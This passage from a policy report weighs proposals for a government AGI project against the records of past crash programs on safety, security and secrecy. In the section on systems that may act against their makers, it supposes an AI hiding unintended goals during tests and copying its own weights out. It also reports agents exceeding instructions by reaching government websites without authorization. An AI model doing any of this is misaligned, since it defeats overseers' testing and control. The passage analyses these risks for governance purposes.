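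The project would also have to stop at four checkpoints: before the main training run, after that run, before staff use the model, and before the model gets access to more systems or computing power. At each one, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe. The board could approve the safety case only by a supermajority.

This board, the third feature, would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts it with the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, whose panel of four physicists could only advise. The board would rule on technical safety and leave strategy to others, although she admits that fear of a rival could still influence how much risk its members accept.

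Fourth, an internal audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. She separates the estimators from the managers so that the desire to proceed doesn't distort the estimates. The board would set the acceptable risk, but she suggests no figure. American nuclear regulators, by comparison, expect a reactor design to have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. She concedes that nobody has a well-established way to forecast AI catastrophes yet, so a target might be as hard to verify as Apollo's target of a 0.999 chance of crew survival.

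The fifth feature is a geopolitics division, which would track rival projects. It would be independent of the teams building AGI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. It would also plan for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of model weights and an attempted coup by people inside the project. During a long pause, the United States would tell China that it had stopped and try to negotiate a treaty.

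The sixth feature is a verification project at a national laboratory, because a treaty would need some way to detect cheating. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched uranium, but a data center leaves no physical trace of whether its computations were permitted. The laboratory would therefore study chips that can report or block forbidden computations. It could work with other countries on this technology, which is less sensitive than the AI models.

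The seventh feature is a plan for using AI to do AI research. The board would limit how much authority these systems have and how much they could speed up the work. If research went 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it.

The design specifies who can stop the work and on what evidence, which Apollo failed to do adequately before its fire. But Hastings-Woodhouse thinks researchers may learn to train very advanced models before they can write convincing safety cases for them. Her rules would then delay AGI. She thinks the project should accept that delay, though a government that started the project to win a race might refuse to.

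### What governments have begun

No government is publicly known to have begun an AGI project. The nearest American effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). Officials compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to McKenzie (2025). The Department of Energy (2025) says the mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years.

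The department is building a platform that combines AI, supercomputers and federal scientific data. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* lists the order's six priorities: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors and microelectronics.

Nuclear News' *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* (2026) reports that the department invited applications for $293 million in funding in March 2026. On 22 July the department announced the first projects in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026). It chose 278 from more than 5,000 applications. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* ("The US officially launches the Genesis Mission", 2026) reports that universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87 and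 companies only 19.

The largest Genesis Mission award was $60 million over three years for using AI to develop nuclear reactors, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). The article also cites a White House figure of $5 billion in federal commitments to the mission. That figure is not the total for the 278 projects. The Energy Department did not disclose that total in its announcement, according to MyChesCo's *Energy Department Selects 278 AI Research Projects Under Genesis Mission*.

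Genesis applies AI to particular scientific problems and does not bring the leading companies' work on general AI under government direction, so it is not an AGI project. Even the full $5 billion is only about 2 percent of one year's spending in Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project. The Department of Energy, which reports 297 projects in the first year, now uses a more ambitious name for the mission's work, "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", but the stated purpose is still scientific research. Genesis could still make an AGI project easier to start, since Harris and Harris consider the same department the most likely to oversee one.

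China's intentions are harder to judge. Harris and Harris suggest that a one-trillion-yuan Chinese investment in AI infrastructure, announced in January 2025, could be a first step towards a national superintelligence effort. But the government could also fund the AI industry without running its own project.

### The proposals against the three goals

In the table, a goal is measurable if the proposal gives a condition that an outsider could later check, at least in principle, and vague otherwise.

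| Proposal | Safety | Security | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Vague: use a lead over China to allow time for safety | Vague: protect models and research from rival states | Vague: move researchers to a secure site |
| US-China Commission's recommendation | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Warp Speed for AI (Washington Examiner) | Absent | Vague: protect companies from hostile foreign entities | Absent |
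| US superintelligence project (Harris and Harris) | Vague: halt if control looks too difficult | Measurable: meet the SL5 standard | Vague: protect research, but not the project's existence |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Vague: stop unless models are proven safe | Vague: be among the most secure facilities on Earth | Vague: classify research and punish disclosure |
| Draft treaty (Forethought) | Vague: test models to minimize loss of control | Measurable: prevent theft even by state-level cyberattack | Absent |
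| Seven safety features (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Partly measurable: checkpoints and binding votes, but no limit on risk | Vague: secure the weights and plan for their theft | Absent |
| AI 2040 (AI Futures Project) | Partly measurable: no superintelligence before 2040 | Absent for research, which rivals can read | Absent: all AI research is public |

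## Whether the historical rates apply to AGI projects

Based on the tally, a new program has a 19 percent chance of fully meeting its safety goal, a 56 percent chance for security and a 7 percent chance for secrecy. An AGI project would differ in important ways from a program to build a bomb or a Moon rocket, but most of the differences are reasons to lower these rates rather than ignore them.

### The case for using the rates

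Government planners have already misjudged how close AGI was. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing what people would now call AGI. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas 2020) judges that DARPA had a very primitive understanding of the problem and wrongly thought it was ready for a big engineering push. The outside view is meant to correct this kind of overconfidence.

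Rivalry can make speed seem more necessary than it is. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but Hitler decided against a crash program to build one in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). His experts expected a bomb to take three to four years, which was too long to affect the war. American officials did not know about his decision. The leaders of an AGI project would also have to guess at a rival's progress, and would have reason to assume it was rapid.

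Supporters of an AGI project often cite the earlier crash programs. In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, complain that people who make such comparisons borrow the "implications of success" of famous programs. Anyone who cites the Manhattan Project as proof that a government could build AGI quickly should also accept that it lost the bomb's design to spies. Supporters can consistently reject the comparison altogether, but then they need other evidence for a government project.

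### Four differences from past programs

This table gives a judgement of how each difference should move the three rates.

| Difference | Safety | Security | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies already build AI and many people use it | Raise slightly | Lower slightly | Lower |
| The goal is less clear than a bomb | Lower | No clear change | No clear change |
| Model weights are easy to copy | No direct change | Lower | No clear change |
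| The system may act against its makers | Lower | Lower | Lower slightly |

However, a modern project would face stricter safety standards than the bomb programs did and could learn from their mistakes, so a reader could reasonably raise the safety rate before making any of the changes above.

### Companies already build it

Poneman, a former US deputy energy secretary, points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that the main researchers, intellectual property and investment in AI are in the private sector. The Manhattan Project could gather most of the people it needed because many of Europe's best physicists had fled to the United States and the country was at war. A peacetime government would have to persuade AI researchers to leave well-paid jobs at competing companies.

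The secrecy rate would be lower for AGI projects than for the historical programs, because thousands of people outside a project would understand what it was doing. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that AI knowledge has spread irreversibly since 2017, and that trying to restrict it would probably fail and hold back American progress. They are probably right about the basic methods, but a project could still hide its newest methods and results.

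Wide use of earlier AI systems should help with safety, because an AGI project would begin with years of experience of how they fail. This justifies raising the safety rate only slightly, because a much more capable system may fail in new ways.

Another consequence of private development, according to Gibbons, is that the head of each AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. She compares this power to the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a released model does its damage through people who misuse it. She quotes two other experts, who found "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing such a system to the public.

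The two vaccine programs on the core list are closer to a public release, and rare harms from the vaccines appeared only after the trials. If an AGI project planned to release its system, these programs would be a better guide to its safety than the three bomb programs. However, the safety rate does not count the deliberate misuse that worries Gibbons.

### The goal is less clear

In 2019, Martin and Halina listed five advantages that the Manhattan Project had and AI lacked: settled science, a clear problem, a concentration of experts, enormous funding and the fear of a Nazi bomb. Everyone at the Trinity test knew the bomb worked, but researchers don't agree on how to recognize AGI.

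These are mostly reasons to doubt that a crash program would achieve AGI. They have less bearing on whether it would avoid accidents or theft, which is what the rates measure. An unclear goal does make safety harder, because testers can't tell whether a system is misbehaving unless they know what it should do. Officials would also find it harder to say when the project was finished, so the rush could continue from one model to the next.

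Levin and Maas offer a way to judge whether AGI is a "Manhattan Project away". They describe a problem as having a small surface area if only a few people can usefully work on it at once, and a large one if it divides into many parts that teams can tackle in parallel. Spending 40 percent of America's GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which parts to work on. By 1942 physicists had a roadmap, and money could buy speed. Levin and Maas call this stage the runway, and they suggest six signs that a field has reached it:

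- Researchers have divided the remaining work into clear sub-problems.
- They can estimate how much extra computing, data or training time improves the results.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights.
- Several approaches to each obstacle can go ahead at the same time.
- Tests give quick answers.
- Companies and governments behave as if they expect success, for instance by seeking far more money.

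In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. They estimated that a Manhattan-sized effort would cost about $80 billion a year, which they considered more than the private sector could afford. The largest cloud companies were forecast to spend nearly four times that on infrastructure in 2025 alone. By this measure at least, the field now looks much more like physics in 1942 than it did in 2020, although investors can be wrong.

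Their argument also supports the claim that haste would recur. Governments can cooperate fairly easily while AGI looks distant. Once one government thinks it could build AGI quickly, it will suspect that its rival could too, and it may start first as a precaution. If it has misjudged the science, the project may end like SDI, with its safety never tested. If it has judged correctly, the project's managers will be under great pressure to skip tests.

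### Weights can be copied

The Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors before it could use the bomb design it had stolen. A thief with a copy of an AGI model's weights would need only enough suitable chips to run it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a state might get that copy. The largest cyber-espionage organizations employ more than 1,000 people. They could attack the network, recruit staff, tamper with hardware before delivery and measure a building's power use for clues to the model's design, all at once.

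The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. Copying five terabytes through a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take about 46 days, long enough for defenders to notice. A project could also restrict access to the weights. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research organization RAND, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory staff do not need to read the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA began requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, and an AGI project could do the same.

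These defenses weaken once people outside the project can use the model. A rival can train a smaller model to imitate the original's answers, a technique called distillation, and researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Nevo knows of no way to connect a model to the internet and reliably prevent anyone from extracting its weights. A project that never released its model would avoid this problem but give up many of the benefits that supporters promise.

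Poor security could also harm safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) recounts an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord reasons that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Developers who put off safety research until just before they reached powerful AI would then have very little time to do it. If he is right, a national project is less likely to have a lead it can use to slow down, as Aschenbrenner hopes.

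### The system may act against its makers

Unlike a bomb core, an AI system could pursue a goal its makers did not intend. It might hide this during tests, because being found out would get it retrained. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for such a system than for a rocket engine. The system might also copy its own weights to a computer outside the project, which would be both a security and a safety failure.

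Companies have already seen milder versions of this problem. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). These incidents do not show that the agents were hostile, because a merely persistent system may also ignore a restriction that gets in the way of a task.

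No program on the core list could have lost control of an AI system, so the safety rate doesn't reflect that hazard. Accounting for it means lowering the rate, by a little for a reader who thinks AI systems will probably stay under control and by a lot for one who doesn't.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

The accidents in the core list killed and injured people, but the programs and their societies survived and could learn from the accidents, as NASA did after the Apollo fire. An opinion article in Common Dreams warns that a second Manhattan Project "may well push us over the edge". If an AGI project could cause a disaster from which humanity never recovered, the rate of ordinary accidents would be the wrong thing to forecast.

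One such disaster could be loss of control to an AI system. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Hadshar and Davidson, also considers a permanent dictatorship, in which a small group uses its control of the most advanced AI to seize power and keep it. That could happen even if the AI did exactly what its operators wanted. The tally's three goals do not cover this outcome, because a project could have no accidents, thefts or leaks and still give a few people permanent power.

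The chance of an irreversible accident is the chance of a serious accident multiplied by the share of serious accidents that would be irreversible:

*P*(irreversible) = *P*(serious accident) × *s*

The lenient estimate gives a program a 31 percent chance of missing its safety goal entirely. With that figure, the result depends almost wholly on *s*:

| Share of serious accidents that are irreversible (*s*) | Chance of an irreversible accident |
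|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 3,100 | 0.01% |

Forecasters cannot use the ten programs to estimate *s*. None of the programs caused an irreversible disaster, but if one had caused human extinction, nobody would be here to count it. Forecasters can learn nothing about AI from the finding that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. They have to estimate *s* from arguments about how AI systems behave and from experiments on those systems.

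A small risk per project adds up over several projects. If rival governments and companies ran five projects and each had an independent 3 percent chance of an irreversible accident, the chance of at least one would be 14 percent (1 − 0.97⁵). If accidents were survivable, later projects could learn from earlier ones, so their risk might be lower.

A good reply to this objection is that serious disasters often have smaller precursors with the same causes. An AGI project as complacent as NASA was before the Apollo fire would be more likely to suffer a disaster of any size, so the rate of ordinary accidents is some guide to how well such organizations manage danger. But it is a poor guide to the worst case if the most capable systems fail differently from weaker ones, or if the first serious failure is irreversible.

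### One state project or several companies

Even if a state project had only a 56 percent chance of keeping AGI secure, that might be better than the chance if companies carried on. The decision depends on the difference between the two chances, but nobody has compiled a tally of company-led crash programs to compare with these ten.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a single AGI project is inevitable. If it were, the comparison would be pointless. Training costs may rise so high that only a few projects can afford them, but the market could support a second project if the revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of training it. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and a government worried about national security could use contracts, partnerships or regulation without merging the companies. Martin and Halina suggest that the electrical grid is a better comparison for AI than the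 atomic bomb. Private companies built the grid piecemeal, governments regulated it later, and electricity became vital to every army without any government needing a secret laboratory to get it.

The effect of merging several AGI projects on security is uncertain. A merger would leave fewer systems to protect and give the defenders more money and government help. It would also create a more valuable target, which rivals might attack sooner and harder. Some weak points grow with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could be harder to protect than a few small ones. Hadshar and Davidson expect that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that rivals would try harder to steal them, and they cannot say which effect is larger.

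The number of projects matters. If three companies each had a 75 percent chance of keeping their models from rivals, and the chances were independent, the chance that all three would succeed would be 42 percent (0.75³). A single state project with a 56 percent chance would be less secure than any one of the companies, but more likely to succeed than all three together. This advantage would disappear if only the leading company had a model worth stealing.

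*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives another reason to expect attacks. Its central idea, as Hatz explains, is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which adapts the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every major power could damage the others' AI infrastructure, none could safely try to dominate with superintelligence. A government project openly racing for such dominance would invite sabotage, making its security goal harder to meet. The threat of sabotage is less certain to keep the peace, because a government may not know how far a rival has progressed or whether an attack would work.

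In *The Manhattan Trap*, another paper from 2025, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race is self-defeating. A country would race because it thought superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, its rivals have a strong reason to stop it, even by war. Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is possible because each side would prefer mutual restraint if it could trust the other. Levin and Maas are more pessimistic. They expect governments on the runway to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. The two papers disagree about whether a government would prefer winning a dangerous race to having no race at all.

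Merging the American AGI projects might not slow the race with China. It would remove competition between American companies, but regulation could also reduce that competition, and rivals sometimes compete to look safer. Pooling computing power could give the United States a bigger lead and so more time for safety. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and pausing would be politically hard for an American project founded to beat China.

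Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power. With several companies, experts at one can spot wrongdoing at another, and customers can switch. A single project could preserve some of these benefits through rules, such as letting many companies sell access to its models. But those rules would be government policy, and officials could abandon them once the project became powerful. Their best guess is that centralizing would probably be harmful, although they call the question very unclear. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 percent. Someone who thought the chance was much higher, and that a single project would reduce it, could reasonably conclude the opposite.

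Chessen and Martell share the worry about secret, centralized power and would prefer a public, civilian project modeled on Apollo that would spread AI through schools, hospitals and small businesses. But they also want to protect expensive models from theft. Apollo never had a security goal like this, so its record can't show how well their project would meet it.

OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 is some evidence about the alternative. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. Its head of safety systems told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

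In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes three-stage safeguards for AI in development") reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. Monitors automatically stop the job if they detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving an order.

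This shows that a private company can stop work to its own disadvantage, but it is weak evidence that companies would do so reliably, because the pause lasted only 11 days, it followed a problem, and the company decided when to resume. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's view that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, praise competition because it "helps prevent a concentration of power", but they also want shared safety standards. They have a commercial interest in staying independent. Even so, regulated companies are a more realistic alternative to a state project than unregulated ones.

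*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) treats governing AI at home as more urgent than international frameworks. A country that could not make its own companies pause would struggle to keep an international promise to pause.

### A worked example for security

A forecaster can start with the security rate and adjust it for the ways an AGI project would differ. The adjustment is easiest with odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A rate of 56 percent gives odds of 1.29 (4.5 to 3.5, from Jeffreys' estimate). Each difference then multiplies the odds by a factor:

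new odds = old odds × *f*₁ × *f*₂

Each factor is how common a feature would be among programs that kept their technology, divided by how common it would be among programs that lost it. A factor below 1 lowers the chance of success. Multiplying the factors assumes that no danger is counted twice.

Because model weights can be copied, an AGI project's odds of meeting its security goals are clearly lower, but how much lower depends on how far one trusts isolated data centers. It is unclear whether differences in staffing raise or lower the odds. Few people need access to the weights, and modern monitoring is better than anything Groves had on the Manhattan Project. But by one measure, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, so a project might be unable to finish background checks on many of the people it wanted to hire.

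The starting rate is also open to dispute. In three of the seven programs with a countable security score (the Soviet bomb, the Soviet lunar program and Corona), no rival is known to have seriously tried to steal the technology. Of the other four (the Manhattan Project, the British bomb, SDI and Warp Speed), only SDI fully met its security goal, which gives a Jeffreys estimate of 30 percent. Since China would almost certainly try to steal an AGI model, these four programs are arguably the better comparison, although they are a very small sample.

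These factors are illustrative, since nobody has the data to measure them.

| Reader | Factor for copyable weights | Factor for staff | Result starting from 56% | Result starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.8 | 2 | 67% | 41% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1 | 39% | 18% |
| Pessimistic | 0.2 | 0.5 | 11% | 4% |

Reasonable readers can therefore end up anywhere between 4 and 67 percent, even before they allow for the wide interval around each starting rate. The exercise is still useful because it shows where they disagree. The optimist's and pessimist's adjustments for each of the two differences are a factor of four apart, so evidence about vetting would narrow the gap as much as evidence about data centers. For a reader who starts at 30 percent, a third factor for China's determination would count it twice, because the choice of cases already accounts for it.

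### Forecast or checklist

Using any of these rates as a forecast assumes that the ten programs are similar enough to an AGI project, and the adjustments above show that the forecast would be imprecise. The rates are best used to challenge confident claims. Someone who says that a national project would be 95 percent likely to keep its models from China is claiming odds of 19 to 1. Getting there from 56 percent requires factors that together multiply the odds by about 15, and the person making the claim should explain which features of the project would have that effect.

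Using this history as a checklist requires much less similarity between past programs and AGI projects than using it to estimate rates. An engineer can learn from the Apollo fire without assuming that AI resembles a spacecraft. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that many of their uses of that history do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

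| What happened | Question for the designers of an AGI project |
|---|---|
| NASA classed the fatal Apollo rehearsal as non-hazardous because the rocket held no fuel. | Do the safety rules cover training and internal tests, or only public release? |
| Officials began the swine flu vaccinations without agreeing on what evidence would make them wait. | What result would stop the next training run, and who set that limit beforehand? |
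| Fuchs could attend technical meetings across Los Alamos. | How many people can read the full weights, and can any of them make a copy alone? |
| The United States raced against a German sprint that Hitler had declined. | Who checks claims about a rival's progress, and would they gain from going faster? |

Companies and governments can use these questions even if no state project begins. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) could continue. That addresses the first question, though the company admits that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration. Its later proposal for shared standards leaves the second question open because it does not specify the first threshold or what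 evidence would be enough to pass it.

A checklist based on past failures will miss new kinds of failure. None of the ten programs built a machine that could work against its makers, so designers have to study that hazard in AI systems, starting with incidents such as those OpenAI disclosed in September.
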